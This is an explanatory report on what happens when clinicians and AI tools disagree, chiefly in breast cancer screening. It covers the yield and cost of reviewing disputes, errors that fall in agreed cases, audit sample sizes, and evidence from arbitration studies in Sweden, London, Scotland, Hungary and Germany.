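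Their argument is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. Whether a bone is broken doesn't depend on the patient's values or on what evidence the doctor and the AI each have. The example is also invented, so it doesn't show how common each kind of disagreement is. And someone has to look at a disagreement to tell which kind it is. The argument therefore counts against automatically asking for a second opinion, but not against a quick look, which may be enough to show that the AI lacked a crucial fact.

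### What each finding costs

Supporters of escalation reply that a low yield can be acceptable if reviews are quick and the missed findings are serious. The cost of each finding is:

cost per finding = cost per review / yield

In the Dutch study, the external radiologist reviewed all 5,289 disputed X-rays in less than five hours, or about three seconds each. That pace was possible because most of the AI's false alarms were obvious and the software presented the cases in batches with the suspicious areas highlighted. The review identified 47 missed findings, about one for every 113 X-rays, and the hospitals confirmed 35 of them, about one for every 151.

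The next table compares this with what it would have cost to give every dispute a full reading. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists took an average of 2.79 minutes per patient, and the researchers paid the companies that supplied most of the radiologists between $7.50 and $13 per reading. The table's costs for quick reviews use the same rate of pay per minute.

| | Quick review | Full reading |
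|---|---|---|
| Time for all 5,289 disputes | 5 hours | 246 hours |
| Time per finding by the external reviewer | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| Time per confirmed finding | 9 minutes | 7 hours |
| Reviewer's pay per confirmed finding | $23 to $40 | $1,130 to $1,960 |

At the lower price, the reviews would be good value if even a small share of the findings changed a patient's treatment. One of the X-rays, from a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer, had originally been reported as normal. The AI marked a spot on the lung that turned out to be cancer that had spread. Not every finding was as important, and about half of the missed nodules were smaller than a centimetre. The study had no data on what happened to the patients.

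The calculation leaves out the price of the software, the hospitals' own checks and any further scans. Three seconds may also be too short. Nobody re-examined the 5,242 disputes that the external radiologist dismissed, and the radiologist could not see patients' earlier images. Some of the dismissed cases may have contained real misses. If so, the true yield was higher than 0.9%, but a reviewer would have needed more time to find them.

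Reviewing a CT scan, which contains many images, or a treatment plan would probably also take longer. In Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues' study, the reviewer examined 273 disputed scans for each one in which they rejected the original report. At three minutes per scan, that would take almost 14 hours. A hospital could reduce this work by escalating only the disagreements most likely to matter. Topff and colleagues cite a study by Cavallo and colleagues that used software to look only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. The software flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended 34 of the reports, so each correction took about one and a half reviews.

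## How many errors fall in disputed cases and how many in agreed ones

Supporters and sceptics of escalation disagree partly because they make different assumptions about where errors fall. A hospital that reviews its disputed cases will find most of its mistakes if most of them are there, but if many are in agreed cases, it could settle every dispute correctly and still send patients home with the wrong diagnosis. To find out where errors fall, researchers need evidence about both agreed and disputed cases from a source other than the person and the AI.

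Many studies don't collect the data needed to count errors in agreed cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a prospective study in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram. The study counted a woman as free of cancer if nobody recommended further tests. That is good enough for counting the cancers each method detects, which was the aim, but if all three readers missed a tumour, their readings would count as correct.

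### Two radiologists and an AI

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, shows most clearly which disagreements involve cancers. Two radiologists and an AI separately read the mammograms of 54,991 women in 2021 and 2022. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates for each combination of readers.

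| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Share recalled | Cancers confirmed | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 | 283 |

The two radiologists disagreed about 2,490 women. The AI also flagged a quarter of these women, and about 10% of those it flagged had a confirmed cancer, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A programme with too little time to discuss every disagreement would therefore do well to start with the women the AI flagged.

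Many hospitals have only one radiologist per image, so they would be comparing one human answer with the AI's. The results below, averaged over the trial's two radiologists, show roughly what those hospitals would find.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Confirmed cancers | Chance of confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI | 800 | 168 | 21% |
| AI only | 2,202 | 50 | 2.2% |
| Radiologist only | 1,558 | 14 | 0.9% |
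| Neither | 50,431 | 5 | 0.01% |

The radiologist and the AI disagree about 7% of the women, compared with about a third of cases in the datasets used to test the hybrid confirmation tree. The radiologist misses about 54 of the 235 confirmed cancers. The AI flags about 50 of those 54 (92%), while a second radiologist would flag about 35 (65%). Finding each extra cancer takes more reviews with the AI (about 44) than with a second radiologist (about 36), because the AI flags more women than a radiologist typically does.

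The trial hospital has made a bolder claim. Capio S:t Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* ("Ten times more cancers found when AI has flagged a mammogram") reports that 25% of recalled women flagged by the AI and one radiologist had cancer, against 2.5% of those flagged by two radiologists but not the AI. If the women flagged by both radiologists and the AI are included in the second group, its cancer rate rises to about 19%.

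All these figures count only the cancers that doctors confirmed after a recall. The consensus meeting decided not to recall about 1,800 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, and none of the three readers flagged about 49,500 others. Some of these women may have had cancer. The researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. Until they do, the capture share of 92% is probably too high, because it leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed. The AI-only row probably contains too few cancers, because the meeting recalled so few of those women.

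German screening data show a larger difference between the two kinds of dispute. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI warned radiologists about 2,233 mammograms that they had judged normal, and 204 of the women screened (9.1%) had cancer. Radiologists sent another 8,032 mammograms to a consensus meeting although the AI had marked them as normal, and only 20 of those women (0.25%) had cancer. The German AI gave a warning only when it was highly confident, which helps explain why cancer was so much more common among its warnings than among the Swedish AI's flags. The radiologists' judgments weren't fully independent of the AI's, because they could see which mammograms it had marked as normal.

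### Cancers that screening and the AI both missed

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, show which errors disagreement fails to catch. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used past examinations with known outcomes to test a product approved for sale in Europe. Screening had detected 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 were interval cancers. The next table shows how many the AI would have flagged or cleared at four thresholds.

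| Share of examinations the AI flags | Interval cancers it flags | Interval cancers it also clears | Screen-detected cancers it clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 696 (38%) | 1,116 | 423 |
| 20% | 974 (54%) | 838 | 200 |
| 30% | 1,187 (66%) | 625 | 107 |
| 50% | 1,470 (81%) | 342 | 21 |

When the AI flagged a tenth of the examinations, 1,116 of the 1,812 interval cancers were in agreed cases, where both the AI and the programme found nothing. The risk was much higher in disputed cases, where at least 6.8 of every 1,000 women whom the AI flagged but the programme sent home had an interval cancer, compared with about 1.2 per 1,000 in agreed cases. Agreed cases accounted for most of the cancers because they included so many more women.

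Lowering the threshold moves cancers from the agreed cases to the disputed ones, with diminishing returns. Reviewing a random tenth of examinations would catch about a tenth of the interval cancers, and the AI catches almost four times as many at the first threshold. When it flags half of all examinations, it catches only 1.6 times as many as a random half would.

The 92% in Sweden covers cancers that one radiologist missed but another reader flagged, while the 38% here covers cancers that a whole screening programme missed, which are likely to be harder to see. A single radiologist misses both kinds. Applying the Swedish rates to the cancers that screening detected, and adding the interval cancers, gives a capture share of about 60% for one radiologist working with an AI that flags a tenth of examinations. This estimate is rough because it combines two AI systems and two populations, but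 it is probably more realistic than either figure alone.

Some cancers that screening misses show no visible sign on the images, so they are not reading errors. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 interval cancers, knowing that cancer had developed, and saw no sign of it in 19. The AI had given low scores to 19 of the 46, including 12 of the 19 with no visible sign. The other seven low-scoring cancers had some visible sign that the screening radiologists and the AI had both passed over, though in a few of these the sign may have been too vague to justify a recall.

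An AI can also flag the right case but mark the wrong area. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women who had had breast surgery or had markers left from a biopsy. The AI gave an intermediate or high score to 10 of the 18 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening, but in seven of those 10 it marked a different part of the breast. A hospital that compared only yes-or-no answers might therefore record 10 useful disagreements, although a reviewer who examined the marked areas would have found only three of the 18 tumours.

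RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025) describes a study in which an AI did better, correctly locating nearly a third of interval cancers. These cancers tended to be larger and were more likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. Reviewing disagreements might therefore prevent more harm than we would expect from the number of missed cancers it catches, although finding a fast-growing tumour earlier does not always change the outcome.

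Some interval cancers come from cases on which not everyone agreed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Swiss radiologists had noticed something at the previous screen and held a consensus discussion in 26% of the cases that became interval cancers, compared with about 10% of screenings usually. The women whose cases were discussed were at higher risk, but the radiologists still didn't find their cancers at that screen.

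### Consultants and trainees in Singapore

Whether the human or the AI is right when they disagree depends on which human is reading. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 radiologists in Singapore on the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Biopsies or two years of follow-up established which women had cancer. The radiologists read the images alone and then, after a month's break, with the AI's results in view.

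The paper's counts of disputes match the radiologists' accuracy with the AI but not their unaided accuracy, so these disagreements remained after the radiologists had seen the AI's answer. The counts also imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and raised 23 false alarms. We can use these figures to calculate how many errors the AI and the radiologists shared.

| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
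|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Disputed | 319 (16%) | 380 (19%) | 838 (19%) |
| AI right in disputed readings | 174 (55%) | 238 (63%) | 560 (67%) |
| Both wrong in agreed readings | 151 (9%) | 154 (10%) | 388 (11%) |
| Capture share for human errors | 54% | 61% | 59% |

The AI was right in a larger share of its disagreements with trainees than with consultants, as expected when the human is less accurate. But it was also right in slightly more than half of its disagreements with consultants, so a hospital that always accepted the consultant's answer in these cases would have been wrong more often than right.

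Experience made less difference to the share of errors that fell in disputed readings. At every level of experience, 39% to 46% of errors were in agreed readings. The AI missed 40% to 47% of the cancers that the radiologists missed, compared with about 20% expected if their errors had been independent. Some cancers were probably hard for everyone, and some radiologists may have accepted the AI's "no cancer" against their own first impression. If the radiologists had read without seeing the AI's result, a larger share of the errors might therefore have fallen in disputed readings.

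The direction of disagreement was also less predictably related to cancer than in Sweden. In disputes between the AI and consultants, 67% of the readings that only the AI flagged were cancers, compared with 80% of those that only the consultants flagged, though neither percentage applies to ordinary screening. Consultants who flagged a mammogram after seeing that the AI had not may have had a particularly good reason.

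### When the reference standard is itself a judgment

Outside cancer screening, researchers often have to rely on more people's judgment to decide what was true. A Japanese hospital used AI Monshin, a program that asks patients about 20 questions on a tablet and gives the doctor a list of ten possible diagnoses. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022) reviewed the records of 146 patients who had an unplanned admission within two weeks of an outpatient visit, and identified a diagnostic error at the first visit in 16.

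Doctors had made errors with 11 of the 69 patients (16%) whose final diagnosis was missing from the AI's list and 5 of the 69 (7%) whose final diagnosis was on it. The difference was not statistically significant. It also compares cases the AI got wrong with cases it got right, which nobody could have known at the time. On the day, a hospital can check whether the doctor's own diagnosis is on the list.

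The paper's details of the 16 errors allow a rough comparison. In 12 of them, the doctor's first diagnosis was missing from the AI's list, including two in which the doctor had not reached a diagnosis. If doctors who made no error had the final diagnosis in mind from the start, there were 70 disputed cases with 12 errors (17%) and 68 agreed cases with 4 (6%). Reviewing only the disputed cases, about half the total, would then have covered three-quarters of the errors. With so few errors, the true figures could be quite different, and the doctors had also seen the AI's list.

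Reference labels can also be wrong. In *Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023), six neurologists re-examined 161 difficult brain scans for bleeding. An AI had been wrong or unsure about 91 of the scans, and the original labellers had disagreed about the other 70. After discussion and a vote, the neurologists changed the label on 48 scans (30%).

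Each scan either showed bleeding or did not, so every changed label also changed whether the AI counted as right. Of the AI's answers on these scans, 28 supposed errors became correct and 20 correct answers became errors, which raised its accuracy from 44% to 49%. Anyone who trusted the old labels would have blamed the wrong side in many cases, even though the AI's overall accuracy changed little. The new labels were still expert opinion, so some of them may also be wrong.

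Human labels were also sometimes wrong in an office task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a language model decided which permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, an AI agent would need for various jobs. An expert made 688 of the same decisions without seeing the model's answers, and the two differed on 20. On review, the expert had been wrong in 10, the model in eight, and two were ambiguous. But when they both rated how sensitive the data were, the expert was right in 17 of 24 disputes and the model in six, with one ambiguous.

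The same expert made the original human decisions and settled the disputes after reading the model's reasons, which could have biased the results either way. The review did not recheck the other 668 permission decisions, so the model's apparent rise in accuracy from 97.1% to 98.8% after the corrections assumes that every decision on which it agreed with the expert was right.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared human grades for 1,000 proofs with the combined verdict of three inexpensive AI models, which passed a proof only if all three did. Their combined verdict differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-graded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the human on 22 and the AI judges on 18. The sample overrepresented proofs that the AI judges had passed. After adjusting for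 this, GPT-5.5 sided with the AI judges in about 48% of the disputes.

Some of those disputes came from a difference in grading scales. The human could award any mark from 0 to 7, with 6 needed to pass, but the AI judges could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the AI judges passed and the human failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. An AI judge that rated such a proof as mostly right had to round its mark up to 6 or down to 1. GPT-5.5 is also an AI, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the models it was checking. GPT-5.5 did not re-grade the 879 proofs on which the original graders agreed.

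### Errors that people and AI share

Dermatology offers direct evidence that the same cases are hard for both people and AI. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had fallen at random, all five would have misclassified at most about three of the same images.

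Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. They didn't see the true labels.

| | Images all networks got wrong | Images all networks got right |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Share of melanomas identified | 53% | 90% |
| Agreement among dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.28 | 0.46 |

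The dermatologists agreed less with one another on the images that the networks got wrong, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people. A second dermatologist would therefore sometimes have raised a doubt even where the AI did not. Mislabelled images are unlikely to explain much of the result, since the researchers could trace the labels of 254 of the 823 images, and tissue tests had confirmed 245 of those labels.

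These figures do not give the rate of shared errors, because with eight possible diagnoses a dermatologist and a network can both be wrong but give different diagnoses. At most about 70% of the dermatologists' judgments on the difficult images could have been shared errors. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of images for most diagnoses where they could, so the figures don't describe accuracy in an ordinary clinic.

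Poor image quality explained part of the difficulty. The dermatologists considered 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and poor images were more common among the difficult ones. A hospital can catch errors of this kind without relying on human–AI disagreement, by checking each image and retaking the poor ones. The team's automatic check could detect 83% of the blurred images, but it also rejected 37% of the good ones.

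Two people may share even more errors than a person and an AI do. In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist flagged 65% of the known cancers that the first had missed, and the AI flagged 92%. Karin Dembrower, who led the trial, told Capio S:t Göran that radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things. The AI's lower threshold accounts for some of its advantage, but people also usually agreed more with one another than with the AI in the datasets behind the hybrid confirmation tree.

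Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that image classifiers trained on human labels still made consistently different mistakes from people, even when the classifiers were more accurate overall. A simple combination of human and AI answers outperformed people alone, AI alone and a combination of AIs.

Even when two readers make different errors, those errors may not be independent. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had marked 13 of these, but the second reader dismissed them. The first reader, sometimes a person and sometimes an AI, had missed the other 32, so more than two-thirds of the second readers' missed cancers were in agreed cases. Most were small masses or faint irregularities, with a median size of 11 mm. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, so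 some may have been too easily reassured when there were none.

### Auditing agreed cases

A hospital that reviews only disagreements can't tell how many errors it is missing, because it never reviews cases where the clinician and the AI make the same error. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, therefore recommend that organisations also check a random sample of agreements. The sample must be random for its error rate to apply to the other agreements. Staff choosing the cases would tend to pick those that already looked doubtful, and complaints cover only the errors that somebody has noticed.

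The auditors should not see the AI's answer or the first person's, since a wrong suggestion can sway even experienced doctors. Auditors who know they are looking only at agreed cases could still guess that two readers had found nothing unusual, but mixing in some disputed cases would prevent this.

Comparisons of human and AI verdicts should also record the reasons for each verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians and AI judges assessed written answers to patients' questions. When both considered an answer incomplete, they rarely named the same omission. Comparing only the verdicts would have counted these cases as agreements, just as it would count a flag on the wrong part of a breast as a detected cancer.

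A small audit that finds no errors proves little. Suppose auditors check *n* agreed cases chosen at random and find nothing wrong. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When auditors find no errors in a sample of *n* cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is close to 3/*n*, provided the sample has more than about 30 cases. If they check 40 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 7%.

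In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 cases, the doctors and the AI disagree on 1,000, and reviewers find that the doctor was wrong in 400 of those. The next table shows how much the hospital would know about the 9,000 agreed cases if audits of different sizes found no errors among them.

| Agreed cases audited | Highest plausible error rate | Shared errors could number up to | Capture share could be as low as |
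|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 650 | 38% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 266 | 60% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 89 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 94% |

After checking 40 cases, the hospital could not rule out that more than half of its doctors' errors were in agreed cases. It would need to check about 300 to be reasonably confident that reviewing disputed cases catches at least four-fifths of the errors.

Cancer screening needs far larger samples because missed cancers are rare. If there are 1.2 interval cancers per 1,000 agreed examinations, estimating that rate to within a quarter of its true value would take roughly 50,000 examinations. Linking all screening records to later cancer diagnoses is better, but programmes then have to wait for those diagnoses and separate the visible cancers from those no reader could have seen.

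When a hospital doesn't record outcomes, it can audit more efficiently by checking more of the cases that are likely to be difficult, such as blurred images. In the earlier example with 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, 100 agreed cases chosen at random would contain about four shared errors, while 100 from the hard group would contain about 31. The hospital will greatly overstate its error rate unless it reports the two groups separately or weights them by their true sizes. It also needs to check some random cases from the group it believes is easy, because a person and an AI can both be wrong about a case that looks simple.

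## Whether senior review or further tests settle disputes correctly

Escalating a dispute helps a patient only if the next reviewer identifies the right answer. In the datasets behind the hybrid confirmation tree, tiebreakers chose correctly in only about 62% of disputes. Screening programmes might do better, because their arbitrators are trained readers who can discuss a case with a colleague, compare it with earlier images and recall the woman for tests.

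### Arbitration at two London centres

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces the second reader and people arbitrate. They took past records of 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) centres in London and analysed 45,602. Most of the others had images that Google's AI could not process, such as those showing breast implants. After 39 months of follow-up, the team knew of 723 cancers, of which 352 were found at the original screen, 136 were interval cancers and 235 were found at the next screen.

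The team compared two versions of the programme, one using the decisions of the two original readers and the other using the first reader's decision and the AI's. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two versions. They followed each centre's rules. Centre 1 arbitrates only disputes, while centre 2 arbitrates every case that either reader flags, even if both agree.

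| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations at centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations at centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

The human readers probably disagreed less often than two independent readers would have. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI, reports that second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision. Some of the extra arbitration at centre 1 may therefore have come from replacing a human who could copy that decision with an AI that could not.

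The paper estimates that the AI cut reading time by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. However, its own counts give about 34% under that assumption, and the companion study calculated 32% for five screening services. The saving in senior staff's time would be even smaller, because some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations.

The next table shows how arbitration changed the results. Before arbitration, it counts a woman as flagged if either reader flagged her.

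| | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Some form of arbitration was necessary, because the centres would have recalled about one woman in eight if they had recalled everyone whom the first reader or the AI flagged. The arbitrators reduced the recall rate to 3.9% and spared about 3,900 healthy women further tests.

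But they also dismissed 117 cancers. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had flagged 124 of the cancers that surfaced later, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. Arbitration removed most of the AI's main advantage, which was detecting cancers early.

The version with the AI detected 356 of the 723 cancers and the version with only human readers detected 347, a difference that could be due to chance. The team concluded that the AI could replace the second reader without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but would not lead to earlier detection. The companion study had estimated a 17.7% increase in detection from the same change, but it counted cancers before arbitration. The increase after real arbitration was under 3%.

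### The correct flags that arbitrators overruled

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 dismissed cancers, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. Of the 93, the original screening programme had found 13, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen.

The pairs correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%), but they also dismissed 80 of its about 105 correct flags for cancers that surfaced later (76%). For these women, arbitration did no better than dismissing three-quarters of the AI's flags at random.

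Some of the 105 flags were probably right by luck. The AI flagged about 7% of healthy women, so it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if their mammograms had shown nothing unusual. The AI's marks support this explanation. Expert readers had recorded where the cancer was, or would later appear, for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
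| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

An arbitrator who examined the marked area in the last group would have been right to find nothing suspicious there. The dismissals of the 24 women with an accurate mark and no others are harder to explain. False marks may have distracted the arbitrators in some of the remaining cases, since the dismissed cancers averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

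Earlier mammograms also influenced the decisions. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the cases arbitrated in the AI version. For about two-thirds of the dismissed cancers with earlier images, the pairs said the images had changed their decision. An area that has looked the same for years is usually harmless, so this comparison helps arbitrators dismiss false alarms, but it can mislead them when a cancer has changed too little to notice. The AI did not use earlier images, so the arbitrators had reason to think they had relevant information that it lacked.

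The AI also gave them little help in judging its flags, because it drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores or reasons. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and 15 of the 21 who answered a later survey said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. The arbitrators knew which flags came from the AI and may have been biased against them. However, the second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment dismissed correct AI flags about as often when they did not know the source.

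Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence about each area, training it to compare earlier images, and telling readers which of its past flags turned out to be cancer. Arbitrators need this last kind of feedback because they otherwise learn of many false alarms soon after recalling women, but may not learn for years that they dismissed a cancer.

### Using AI after two people have finished

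A programme can instead keep both human readers and use the AI to check their joint decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study that tried this with 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any dispute, all without seeing the AI's answer. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks in view.

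The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them (4.1%), close to the 4.6% recalled in the Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Eleven of the 55 had cancer, which raised the number of detected cancers from 106 to 117. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration because the two human readers had disagreed, and the first arbitrator had wrongly cleared them.

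Most of the reviews were quick.

| Length of review | Women | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less, and they led to seven of the 11 cancer diagnoses. A stricter threshold would have reduced the flagged cases from 1,345 to 896 and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

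Among the women the senior readers did not recall, the reason was that earlier images showed no notable change in 54% of cases and that the marked area looked benign in another 30%. The London arbitrators also relied on earlier images and sometimes dismissed cancers as a result. The Scottish team does not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women the senior readers did not recall had cancer.

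The extra reviews increased the reading workload by about 6%, but the team's simulation suggested that a programme could more than offset this by using the AI as the second reader when it and the first reader both found nothing. If either flagged the mammogram, a second person would read it, much as in the hybrid confirmation tree. This arrangement would still have found every cancer that routine screening detected. Combined with the extra reviews, it would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine screening, with about the same number of recalls and 19% to 31% fewer human readings, depending on whether one, two or three people reviewed each of the AI's flags. But the simulation assumed that first readers would be just as careful if they knew theirs might be the only human reading.

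A Hungarian screening provider had already introduced a similar system. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how it went from a trial at one site to routine use at four. As in Scotland, the two readers and any arbitrator made their decisions without seeing the AI's result.

| Phase | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Additional cancers |
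|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 396 | 6 | 6 |
| Extended pilot | 1,024 | 22 | 13 |
| Routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 |

The extended pilot includes the women from the first pilot, so the total across both is 24 additional cancers, or about one for every 92 reviews. In the first pilot, a single senior radiologist recalled six women and all six had cancer, which is impressive but could also mean that the radiologist recalled women only when the signs were obvious. In the extended pilot, three radiologists gave separate opinions on each flag and one of them made the final decision, whereas in routine use each flag went to only one of the three.

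By then, 23% of the recalled women had cancer, still slightly better than the 19% for ordinary double reading. The provider had also made the AI's threshold stricter between the second and third phases, so the figures cannot show whether one reviewer or three is better. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, and several authors worked for Kheiron, the company that developed the AI used in both Hungary and Scotland.

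The gains were close to what researchers had predicted. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a simulation on 306,839 mammograms, estimated that an extra AI reader would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. The actual figures were 1.0 in Scotland, 1.4 in the extended Hungarian pilot and 0.7 in routine use in Hungary. Reviewers may have been more willing to act on the AI's flags because the programmes had told them to look for what others had missed. The Scottish programme told them to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer.

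### Asking the same radiologist to look again

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study known as PRAIM, describes German screening sites where disputes first went back to the same radiologist. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. PRAIM tracked these warnings among 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using the AI software.

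| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rates the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judges it normal and sees the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepts the warning | 1,077 |
| Programme recalls the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirm cancer | 204 |

The German programme found one cancer for every 11 warnings, compared with one for every 122 extra reviews in Scotland. This doesn't show that the original radiologist is a better judge than a senior colleague, because the German AI rated only 1.5% of mammograms as highly suspicious, while the Scottish AI flagged nearly 15%. The German warnings also followed only one radiologist's reading, whereas the Scottish reviews came after two readers, and sometimes an arbitrator, had already found the easier cancers. According to the paper, the programme would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but the other radiologist might have flagged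 some of them.

In the German programme, looking again took little time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with a warning, compared with 30 seconds on those that the AI left unmarked. If a radiologist accepted a warning, a consensus meeting with at least three radiologists then decided whether to recall the woman.

The weakness of this design is that one person can end the dispute. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the warnings, and if the other radiologist had also judged the mammogram normal, nobody else examined it. Some of the women whose warnings were rejected may have had cancer. The researchers plan to check this with two to three years of follow-up.

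In the opposite kind of dispute, where a radiologist found a mammogram suspicious but the AI had marked it as normal, cancer was rare. Yet the programme recalled the same share of women in these disputes as it did after a warning from the AI.

| | AI warns, radiologist had judged normal | AI marks normal, radiologist is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 (24%) | 1,905 (24%) |
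| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 38% | 1% |

The consensus meetings could probably have dismissed many more of the radiologists' suspicions when the AI found nothing. The researchers calculated that if the programme had accepted every "normal" from the AI, it would have recalled 15% fewer women than standard double reading and still found 16.7% more cancers, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. A programme would have to decide whether it could accept missing the 20 cancers that this approach would miss. Stricter rules at the meetings might avoid most of the needless recalls and still catch some of those cancers.

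Of these designs, the Scottish and Hungarian ones best protect the human readings from the AI's influence, because the readers could not see its answer until they had finished. The London readers had made their original decisions years before the AI read the images. In Germany, radiologists gave their first answer before seeing a warning, but they could already see whether the AI had marked the case "normal", which hinted at its answer.

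None of the programmes had reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's marks. The London pairs, though, looked at the images before they saw the marks and the first reader's notes. Recording a decision at that point would have taken them little extra time and shown how often the marks changed their minds.

### When a test is better than another opinion

Additional reviewers cannot find a tumour that an image does not show. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Swiss radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they saw no sign of cancer in 82 (69%). Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or ultrasound might have shown some of those tumours, because they detect different features of the breast from mammography.

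A test can also help when an AI flags the right woman but marks the wrong place. A reviewer who checks only the marked area will dismiss the flag, whereas an MRI scan examines the whole breast. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the AI marked the right place in only three of the 18 missed cancers. MRI scans found nine of the 18, in women who were already having the scans because they were at high risk. Those scans did not depend on a dispute, so they could also find cancers that the AI had scored low.

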